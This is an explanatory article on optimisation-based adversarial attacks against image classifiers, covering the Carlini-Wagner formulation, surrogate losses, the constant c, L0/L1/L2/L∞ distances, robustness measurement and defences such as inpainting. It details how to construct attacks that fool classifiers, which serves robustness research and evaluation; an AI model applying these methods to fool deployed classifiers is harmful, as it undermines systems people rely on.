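# How distance metrics, objective functions and the constant c shape optimisation-based adversarial attacks

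## Adversarial attacks as optimisation problems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the network then puts it in a different class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported this in deep image classifiers. Such attacks are a security concern, but researchers also use them to measure robustness, because a model is less robust if a smaller change is enough to fool it.

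Finding a small change to an image that makes a model misclassify it is an optimisation problem. Attackers usually solve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces some quantity. Engineers train networks by the same method, but an attack adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's weights. The attacker must first choose how to measure the size of the change, what quantity to use as a stand-in for misclassification, and how heavily to weight that quantity against the size. This weight is the constant c.

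### What the classifier computes

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities F(x) that add up to one. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

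Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and bird, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of a given class, which is 0.17 for cat, 2.17 for dog and 3.17 for bird. Training lowers the cross-entropy of the true class. An attacker can instead raise it for cat or lower it for dog.

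To run gradient descent on the pixels, the attacker must compute how each pixel affects the logits, which requires the network's weights. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore assume complete access to the architecture and all parameters. This is usually called a whitebox attack, the term used in the survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Developers testing their own model already have this access, and whitebox attacks can still be useful to attackers who don't. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers without access trained a substitute model, attacked it, and found that the adversarial examples also worked on the target.

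### From a constraint to a weighted sum

Write δ for the perturbation, the change added to x, and t for the wrong class that the attacker has picked. In Carlini and Wagner's formulation the problem is then:

minimise D(x, x + δ)

such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

D is the distance metric, n is the number of pixel values, and the last condition (a "box constraint") keeps the result a valid image. The condition C(x + δ) = t is hard to handle with gradient-based methods because the label is discrete. A small change to a pixel almost always leaves the label unchanged, so its derivative is zero and gives no direction in which to move. At the boundary between two classes, the label jumps and the derivative does not exist.

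The logits that determine the label do change smoothly. The table shows how two invented perturbations move the cat photograph towards the label "dog".

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Probabilities | Label | Cross-entropy for dog | Dog's shortfall in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | cat | 2.17 | 2 |
| Smaller perturbation | 3, 2.5, 1 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | cat | 1.05 | 0.5 |
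| Larger perturbation | 2.9, 3.1, 1 | 0.422, 0.515, 0.063 | dog | 0.66 | none |

The label shows no progress between the first row and the second, but the values in both right-hand columns fall, so either column could guide a descent. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition on the label with a surrogate objective, a function f chosen so that f(x + δ) ≤ 0 exactly when the classifier outputs t. Many functions satisfy this requirement, but some produce much more effective attacks than others.

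The one that recurs most often is the margin loss. It takes the highest logit among the competing classes, subtracts the target's logit, and cuts the result off at zero:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)_t , 0 )

For the target "dog", the function gives the values in the table's last column: 2, then 0.5, then 0. Except in ties, it reaches zero exactly when the target becomes the predicted class, and it then stops pushing the input towards the target. Carlini and Wagner's final attacks replace the zero in the function with −κ. The confidence parameter κ is the lead in logits that the target must gain before the pushing stops.

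Raw cross-entropy has no such threshold between success and failure. With three classes, the true class "dog" can be the top prediction with a probability just above one third (a cross-entropy of about 1.10), or lose to another class with a probability just below one half (about 0.69), so a value of 0.9 may mean that the attack succeeded or failed. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* how badly an attack can fail when it maximises the cross-entropy of the true class. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the attacker can reach two images. The first makes all classes almost equally likely, with the true class slightly ahead, and has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. The second splits the probability almost evenly between the true class and one wrong class, with the wrong class slightly ahead, and has a cross-entropy of about 0.69.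 Only the second image fools the classifier, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first.

The margin is a wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. Robey and colleagues prove that an adversarial example exists within the permitted perturbation size exactly when the largest margin, over all wrong classes and all permitted perturbations, is positive. In that case, the perturbation that attains the maximum is adversarial. The proof concerns the true maximum, which gradient methods are not guaranteed to reach.

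The requirement f(x + δ) ≤ 0 is smoother than a requirement on the label, but it is still a constraint, and plain gradient descent minimises a function without regard to constraints. Carlini and Wagner take the last step by moving f into the function itself:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A one-pixel example shows how minimising a weighted sum of distance and loss can replace the constrained problem. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ has distance δ² and margin loss max(0.6 − 2δ, 0), so that the label flips once δ passes 0.3. The attack then minimises δ² + c · max(0.6 − 2δ, 0). If c is below 0.3, the minimum is at δ = c, which is short of the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 0.3 or more, the minimum is at δ = 0.3, the smallest change that reaches the boundary. Carlini and Wagner claim that, in general, some c exists for which the weighted sum and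 the constrained problem have the same optimal solution. For a real network, no formula gives this c, so the attack has to search for it.

The weighted sum is older than their paper. Szegedy and colleagues had already replaced the constrained problem with

minimise c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′), such that x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where the loss, commonly cross-entropy, measures how far the classifier is from outputting the target class. They solved it with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and accepts bounds on the variables. Around it ran a line search: solve the problem for one value of c, adjust c, solve again, and look for the value that yields the closest adversarial example. Their c multiplies the distance. Dividing their sum by c gives Carlini and Wagner's form with a weight of 1/c on the loss, so a large constant in the 2013 formulation corresponds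 to a small one in the 2016 formulation. Szegedy and colleagues could promise an exact solution only for convex losses, those with a single valley, and the loss of a deep network as a function of its input is not generally of that kind.

The box constraint needs handling too, unless the optimiser supports it natively, as box-constrained L-BFGS does. Carlini and Wagner tried three methods:

- Clipping every pixel back into range after each step. This upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
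- Clipping inside the objective. Here a pixel can drift beyond the limit, where its derivative is zero and descent has no way to bring it back.
- A change of variables, δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1) − x_i, with the search running over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range whatever w is.

The choice among good objective functions made little difference. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the perturbations can be so small that rounding undoes them. Carlini and Wagner therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) also treats rounding as a growing problem, because the perturbations in recent attacks had become so small.

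### Targets and budgets

The attacks described so far are targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Its margin loss is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, again cut off at zero. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result, one that needs less computation but is often less accurate. They therefore study only targeted attacks, and report results for the easiest target, the hardest one and a random one. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they sample 100 targets when looking for the easiest and hardest. The distinction has since become less sharp. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use a target class only to steer the search, and accept any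 misclassification found along the way.

The problem stated above describes a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Attackers can instead use a fixed-budget attack, which sets a maximum distance ε and looks for any perturbation within that distance that causes an error. *Walking on the Edge* describes the two as "target success, minimal distortion" and "target distortion, minimal probability".

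Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the fixed-budget form in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first came out in 2013 and mainly applied it to the detection of malicious PDF files. They minimised the detector's maliciousness score while keeping the file within a distance d_max of the original. Their attack takes a gradient step and, if the result lies outside the permitted region, projects it back onto the edge. It continues past the decision boundary because a defender can defeat a sample that only just crosses it by shifting the decision threshold slightly, so an attacker does better to go as deep into the "legitimate" side as the budget allows. Projected gradient descent has the same structure, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, presents it as repeated steps up the loss followed by projection.

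Both forms can be used to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given ε. A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy for one ε at a time, while a minimum-norm attack gives it for every ε at once, since one only has to count the inputs whose distance exceeds ε. If the attack finds distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 for four images, robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.4 and 25% at ε = 0.6. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, because the curves of two models can cross, so their ranking at one ε may reverse at another.

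### What a found perturbation proves

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation. If it returns a perturbation of size 0.5, the true minimum is at most 0.5 but might be 0.1. An attack that finds nothing gives no bound because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a harmful perturbation. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within some distance changes the prediction. A loose certificate can fail to establish robustness that the model actually has.

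Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) observes, there may be more powerful attacks that nobody has discovered. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a stronger attack lowers the measured figure and so tightens the bound.

Poor choices of objective, constant and distance metric all make a model look more robust than it is. With an unsuitable objective, descent can get stuck before it reaches a wrong class. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attack may succeed with a needlessly large perturbation. The distance metric can hide a weakness, since Scionis and colleagues note that a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may be much weaker against large changes to a few.

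Computing the true minimum distance to an adversarial example is hard in general. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type built from units that output max(x, 0). No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems efficiently in general. The proof covers the worst case, using networks constructed to encode logical formulas, and the networks people train might be easier. In practice, though, exact methods have been limited to small networks.

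On small networks, researchers can measure how far an attack's result is from the true minimum distortion. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits, and then used a verification program called Reluplex to find the true minimum by binary search. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, Reluplex finished in 38 of the 90 cases, and in those the attack came within 11.6% of the minimum on average. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because descent had stopped at a local minimum, and random restarts did not help much. Marro and Lombardi later pooled seven attacks on small networks and found that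 the pool overestimated the minimum by an average of between 2.04% and 4.65%. Pooling presumably helps, although the two papers tested different networks.

Neither result is strong evidence about large networks, where computing the exact minimum is infeasible and an attack can only be compared with other attacks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that attacks of the time "sometimes drastically overestimate" the minimum. Scionis and colleagues compare each attack with the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool finds for the same input. This is a better test than relying on a single attack, but the gap to the true minimum remains unknown.

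Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks more robust, is an early example of a defence that seemed strong because it was tested against weak attacks. In its initial evaluation, it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then used stronger attacks to find adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

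## The L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances and the perturbations they produce

Carlini and Wagner attacked the distilled networks under three distance metrics, L0, L2 and L∞, and other researchers also use L1. All four measure the size of the perturbation δ, but minimising one produces a very different perturbation from minimising another.

For any p from 1 upwards, the Lp norm of a perturbation with n values is:

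‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. It limits the total change and leaves the attacker free to distribute it.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length. Because it squares each change, one large change costs more than several small ones with the same total.
- L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single value. The attacker can change every pixel by up to that amount at no extra cost.
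- L0 is the number of values that change at all, by whatever amount. Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, because doubling δ does not double it.

Suppose one perturbation changes 100 grey pixels by 0.1 each, and another turns 10 pixels from black to white, a change of 1 each. Both have an L1 size of 10. The first is smaller in L2 (1 against 3.16) and in L∞ (0.1 against 1), while the second is smaller in L0 (10 against 100).

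For the same reason, a budget in one norm has no equivalent in another. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) give typical budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74 and an L1 size of 96, far above the other two budgets. Changing 12 values from 0 to 1 uses the whole L1 budget, but the L∞ size is then 1, about 32 times the L∞ budget.

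### Conventions that change the reported numbers

Carlini and Wagner report every distance on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, their L2 and L∞ figures would be 255 times as large, and L0 would stay the same. Many researchers write L∞ budgets as fractions such as 8/255, where the numerator is the number of brightness levels by which each pixel value may change.

Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so an L0 distance can count either changed pixels or changed channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values changes. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), an earlier L0 attack, counts each channel separately, so a single pixel can add 3 to the total. Carlini and Wagner don't think it is meaningful to consider an attacker who can change one colour of a pixel but not another, but they evaluated both versions when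 comparing their attack with JSMA.

Carlini and Wagner call the L2 distance "root-mean-square", which can mislead because their formula adds up the squares without averaging them. Averaging over the n pixel values would divide the distance by √n, which is 28 for a 28 × 28 MNIST image.

### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how the norm shapes the perturbation. Suppose an image has four pixels and the target class's logit is 0.8 below the predicted class's. Raising the pixels by δ₁ to δ₄ narrows this gap by 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄, with weights w = (4, 2, 1, 1). The attacker needs this sum to reach 0.8.

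Under L∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker may as well change all four pixels by the same amount m. This gains (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)m = 8m, and m = 0.1 is enough.

Under L1, a change of a given size adds the same amount to the distance at any pixel, so the attacker should make the whole change where it gains most. Changing the first pixel gains 4 per unit, and a change of 0.2 there closes the gap.

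Under L2, each further change to a pixel adds more to the distance than the one before, so the best perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. With δ = k·w, the gain is k(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 22k. The attacker needs k = 0.0364, which gives a perturbation of length 0.171.

Under L0, changing any one pixel is enough. A change of 0.8 to the fourth pixel and a change of 0.2 to the first both have an L0 distance of 1. The table gives the size of each solution under all four distances.

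| Distance minimised | Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L2 | (0.145, 0.073, 0.036, 0.036) | 4 | 0.291 | 0.171 | 0.145 |
| L1 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L0 (one of many) | (0, 0, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The perturbation that is smallest in L∞ is twice as large as necessary in L1, and vice versa.

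The general rule uses the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. For a perturbation δ of size s, w·δ is therefore at most s times the dual norm, so the smallest perturbation that closes a gap g has size g divided by the dual norm of w.

The dual norm of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 and L∞ are therefore duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. In the example, the L1 norm of w is 8, its L2 norm is √22 ≈ 4.69 and its L∞ norm is 4. Dividing 0.8 by each gives 0.1, 0.171 and 0.2, the same sizes as before.

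*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a lemma by Melachrinoudis that also gives the perturbation. The change to each pixel is proportional to |w_i|^(q−1) and has the sign of w_i. The exponent is 0 for L∞, so every pixel changes by the same amount. It is 1 for L2 and grows without limit as p falls towards 1. At p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and the four changes are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 : 1. At p = 1.1 it is 10, and the first pixel changes about a million times as much as the third. The lemma doesn't cover L0 because it requires p to be at least 1.

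Deep networks show the same pattern, although they are not linear. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) computed perturbations for VGG-19, an image classifier, at several values of p. As p grew, the perturbation spread over all the pixels, and as p approached 1 it concentrated on a few. Their theory covers networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, with the gradient at the nearest boundary point replacing w. The evidence they cite for flatness comes from cross-sections along random directions, so it is weaker evidence of flatness along the directions an attacker would choose.

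The dual-norm rule also explains why L∞ perturbations of large images can be small. If all n weights equal 1, closing a gap of g takes a total change of g in L1, a length of g/√n in L2, and a change of g/n per input value in L∞. ImageNet classifiers can have hundreds of thousands of input values, so a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the logits.

Changes to individual pixels add up only if each has the right sign. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, random noise typically has to be about √n times larger than the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where n is the number of input values. This holds up to constant factors for every Lp distance with p above 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55. If the classifier uses only one pixel, however, the problem under L∞ effectively has one dimension, and random noise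 does about as well as a deliberate attack.

### How the pixel limits spread a perturbation

The linear example left out the box constraint, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. If the four pixels start at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, they can rise by at most 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

The L1 attacker can now raise the first pixel by only 0.1, which gains 0.4. The other 0.4 has to come from changing the second pixel by 0.2. The smallest L1 perturbation becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0), with a size of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

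The most each pixel can contribute is its weight times its remaining room, which gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. No single pixel reaches 0.8, so the L0 attacker has to change two. The L2 solution shifts slightly, to (0.1, 0.133, 0.067, 0.067), and its L2 norm grows from 0.171 to 0.191. The L∞ solution still fits, because it changes no pixel by more than 0.1.

Croce and Hein prove the general version for L1. An attacker gains the most from a fixed L1 budget on a linear function by pushing the pixel value with the largest weight in magnitude to its limit, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. If the pixels start at uniformly random values, each has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so a budget of ε should spread over roughly 2ε values. Croce and Hein calculate that the expected number is somewhat higher. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, it is more than 24 of the 3,072 values.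 Without the pixel limits, the best step would put the whole budget on one value.

The estimate assumes uniformly random pixels, which real photographs don't have, but it held up reasonably well in practice. In the last iterations of Croce and Hein's attack, the updates changed about 2ε values on average, although they had not set the attack to aim for that number. The pixel limits matter most for L1 because its budgets are so large. Earlier L1 attacks accounted for the limits only approximately, which is partly why they made models look more robust than they were.

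### The distances Carlini and Wagner measured

Carlini and Wagner measured all but L1 on real networks. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which reached 99.5% and 80% accuracy, and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each set. For ImageNet they took Inception v3, a ready-trained network, and 1,000 images that it classified correctly. Their attacks reached the chosen class for every image. The table gives the average distance for the easiest, a random and the hardest target class. (For ImageNet, their own column headings are "untargeted", "average case" and "least likely".)

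| Dataset | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 |
| ImageNet | 48 / 410 / 5,200 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |

The datasets are hard to compare because their images differ in size. For a random target, the 16 pixels changed on MNIST are 2% of the image, while the 410 changed on ImageNet are less than 0.5%. Dividing an L2 distance by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, gives a typical change per value. This is about 16 brightness levels out of 255 on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and half a level on ImageNet. The easiest-target figures for CIFAR-10 are also lower than they should be, because the network already misclassified about a fifth of the images and, as Carlini and Wagner point out, these need no change.

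Under L∞, Carlini and Wagner write that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes each pixel by one brightness level, or 0.0039, which matches the average of 0.004 for the easiest target. The average is about 1.5 levels for a random target and about 2.6 for the hardest, so the claim cannot hold for every image and every label. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the result as "one extreme example".

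These distances depend on the attack as well as on the network. On the same MNIST network, the better version of JSMA needed to change 45 pixels to reach a random target, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change 16. JSMA could not run on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were between 2 and 10 times smaller than the best from earlier attacks for L0 and L2, but only slightly smaller for L∞. Their table has an exception to their claim of finding closer adversarial examples on every metric and dataset. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the older iterative gradient sign method reached an L∞ distance of 0.0078, against their 0.0092. The networks are now a decade old and were not trained to resist attacks, so the figures mainly show how the three distances differ.

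### Which perturbations were visible

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner describe the L0 perturbations as noticeable, but almost all the L2 adversarial examples and most of the L∞ ones as indistinguishable from the original digits. Turning a 7 into a 6 was the worst case for L0 and L∞, and one of the few visible changes for L2. On CIFAR-10, they could not tell any L2 or L∞ example from the original. They judged one sample image per class themselves and didn't test other viewers.

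L0 perturbations stand out because pushing a pixel all the way to black or white adds no more to the L0 distance than changing it slightly, and a smaller change may mean having to alter another pixel. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, tracked Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. As the number of altered pixels fell, the share of them with extreme values rose to around 90%.

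A defender can look for such pixels. Zuo and colleagues mark very dark or very bright values, except in large connected areas such as a bright sky, and fill in the marked pixels from their surroundings (inpainting). They tested this on 1,000 successful adversarial examples per attack, so accuracy before repair was 0%. After repair, the classifiers were right on 87.3% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 96.1% of those from JSMA. On unaltered images, the repair lowered one classifier's accuracy from 100% to 95.6%.

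The two headline figures use different brightness thresholds, each the one that worked best against its attack on the test images. At the threshold that gave 87.3%, the figure for JSMA was 88.8%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to use a single threshold. Even a simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, restored 79.8% and 85.3%.

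Zuo and colleagues also trained a second network to compare each image with its repaired version and flag suspicious differences. On CIFAR-10 it caught 97.1% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack and wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean images. They then tried to evade the network by running the repair inside the attack and restarting whenever the repaired image no longer fooled the classifier, but only 7 of 100 attempts succeeded.

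This is encouraging for the defender, but it is not a strong test because the attack only retried different search paths. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try including the detector in the attack's loss function, which is the more direct way to evade it. They also conclude that future L0 attacks will have to alter a few more pixels in exchange for smaller changes to each.

### Whether L1 attacks need large changes

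The same trade-off exists under L1, where the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few values or spread it out. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much success an L1 attack loses when it cannot make large changes. They fixed the L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any single value at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255. They ran three L1 attacks (APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1) on six ordinary classifiers and, for each of the 18 combinations, looked for the smallest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

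In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or tighter kept at least 95% of the attack's success, which was the requirement for selecting a cap. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. The 97% is partly a result of that requirement, so the fall in the largest change is more informative. With APGD-L1 on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 shrank the median largest change by 97% but reduced the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%.

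Shirian and colleagues measure spread with the "effective support", the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, which is roughly the number of pixels that carry the perturbation. In the linear example it is 1 for the L1 solution, 2.9 for L2 and 4 for L∞. The median effective support rose by 177% across the 18 combinations.

Shirian and colleagues tested whether a capped attack looks less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. They reran the uncapped attack on each image with a budget equal to the total change the capped attack had made. At the same L1 size on ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

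The attack has to apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished perturbations to a cap of 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the success rate was 45 percentage points lower for APGD-L1 and 88 lower for FMN-L1. In the linear example, clipping (0.2, 0, 0, 0) to 0.1 leaves only half the gain the attacker needs, but an attacker who knows about the cap and has an L1 budget of 0.4 can change all four pixels by 0.1 and succeed.

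The example also suggests why the caps hinder the attacks so little. With an L1 budget of 0.2, the attacker must put the whole change on the first pixel, but doubling the budget allows the change to be spread evenly. An attacker whose budget is well above the minimum therefore need not concentrate the change on a few pixels. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the L1 budget, the selected cap became tighter in 10 of the 18 combinations and looser in none. The researchers suggest the same mechanism, but say that their results do not establish it.

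Some of the results depend on how thoroughly the attack searched for perturbations. On ViT-B/16, another ImageNet classifier, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also available to the uncapped attack, so the uncapped attack must have missed many successful perturbations. Comparison with such a weak baseline can make a capped attack's success rate look better than it is. At the selected cap of 4/255, the attack's success rate was 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate that Shirian and colleagues observed.

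Requiring the attack to keep 99% of its success instead of 95% raises the median cap for the ordinary classifiers from 8/255 to 32/255. Results varied much more among classifiers trained to withstand attacks. On two trained against L∞ perturbations, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. So L1 attacks with typical budgets mostly don't need large changes on ordinary classifiers, but this isn't true of every robust one.

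### Arguments for each distance

Researchers have defended each of the four distances. Carlini and Wagner report that Papernot and colleagues, who developed defensive distillation, argued for L0. Croce and Hein argue for L1 because its perturbations leave most of the image unchanged and so should not change the classifier's decision. They regard L1 as a complement to L2 and L∞, which had received most of the attention.

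Szegedy and colleagues used L2 in their 2013 attack. Franceschi and colleagues point out that L2 is the only Lp norm that does not depend on the choice of axes. The L2 distance between two images stays the same when they are described by different coordinates, such as the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values, as long as the new axes are perpendicular and equally scaled. Carlini and Wagner cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that L∞ is the optimal metric.

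Franceschi and colleagues also compare the norms with ordinary image noise. Random noise of a fixed L1 size resembles salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few scattered pixels by a large amount. Noise of a fixed L∞ size resembles the small error that rounding adds to every pixel. These comparisons help in choosing a norm for a particular kind of corruption, but a deliberate attacker need not imitate either kind of noise.

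Carlini and Wagner "pass no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal". They consider none of the metrics a perfect measure of how similar two images look to a person, and leave the search for a better one to future work. They used L0, L2 and L∞ because most earlier attacks had used one of the three. The developers of defensive distillation had also claimed security under L0 and L∞, so testing those claims required the same distances.

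## Minimising distances that gradient descent handles badly

Gradient descent can minimise a distance only if its derivatives show which changes to reduce. The derivative with respect to each value of δ pulls the image back towards the original. The table gives the strength of this pull for the perturbation δ = (0.5, 0.49, 0.01, 0).

| Distance | Pull on 0.5 | Pull on 0.49 | Pull on 0.01 | Pull on 0 |
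|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| L∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Gradient descent handles squared L2 distance well. The gradient for each value is twice the change to that value, so large changes shrink fastest and the gradient falls smoothly to zero as the change does. Squaring matters because the plain L2 distance has no derivative at δ = 0, where an attack usually starts.

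Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) directly. They use Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer. Descent can still get stuck in a local minimum because of f. To reduce that risk, they restart from random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

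### L∞: penalising every large change

The L∞ distance penalises only the largest change. When Carlini and Wagner tried to minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ directly, the results were very poor. In their example, one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.5 − ε, where ε is tiny. The distance term reduces the first change but does nothing to stop the second from growing. After the next step, the first may be slightly below 0.5 and the second slightly above it, so the penalty now applies only to the second. The two pixels can keep alternating in this way while the maximum hardly falls.

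Their repair is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

With τ at 0.45, both pixels in the example exceed the threshold, so the penalty has the same gradient for each. Changes below τ add nothing to the penalty, which is appropriate for L∞ because they don't affect the maximum.

The threshold τ starts at 1. If a round ends with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and begins the next round from the solution it just found. Otherwise it stops. Getting τ below 0.13, the average distance for the easiest target on MNIST, takes 20 reductions. The steps are coarse enough that the result can be up to 11% larger than the true minimum, even if every round finds a solution whenever one exists.

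The penalty as printed is missing an absolute value around δᵢ. If a pixel gets darker by 0.8, then δᵢ is −0.8 and max(δᵢ − τ, 0) is zero, so the attack could darken pixels without being penalised. The printed stopping test has the same omission. *attack_cw.py*, a version of the attack for the Foolbox library that follows Carlini's reference code, uses |δᵢ| in the penalty, so the omission in the paper is probably accidental.

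That version also lowers the threshold τ differently from the paper. If the largest change is already below τ, it first reduces τ to that change and then multiplies it by 0.9, which saves rounds. It continues as long as a round finds any adversarial example, even one with changes above τ, and stops once τ reaches 1/256.

### L0: eliminating pixels one at a time

L0 gives descent nothing to follow. Shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count of changed pixels as it was, and the count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid differentiating L0 at all by using their L2 attack inside a loop:

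1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change. At first this means all of them.
2. Score each of these pixels by multiplying its change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. The product estimates how much the change to that pixel helped to lower f.
3. Freeze the pixel that helped least at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last adversarial example it found.

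Each run of the L2 attack also needs a value of c, which the attack finds by doubling a very small starting value until it succeeds.

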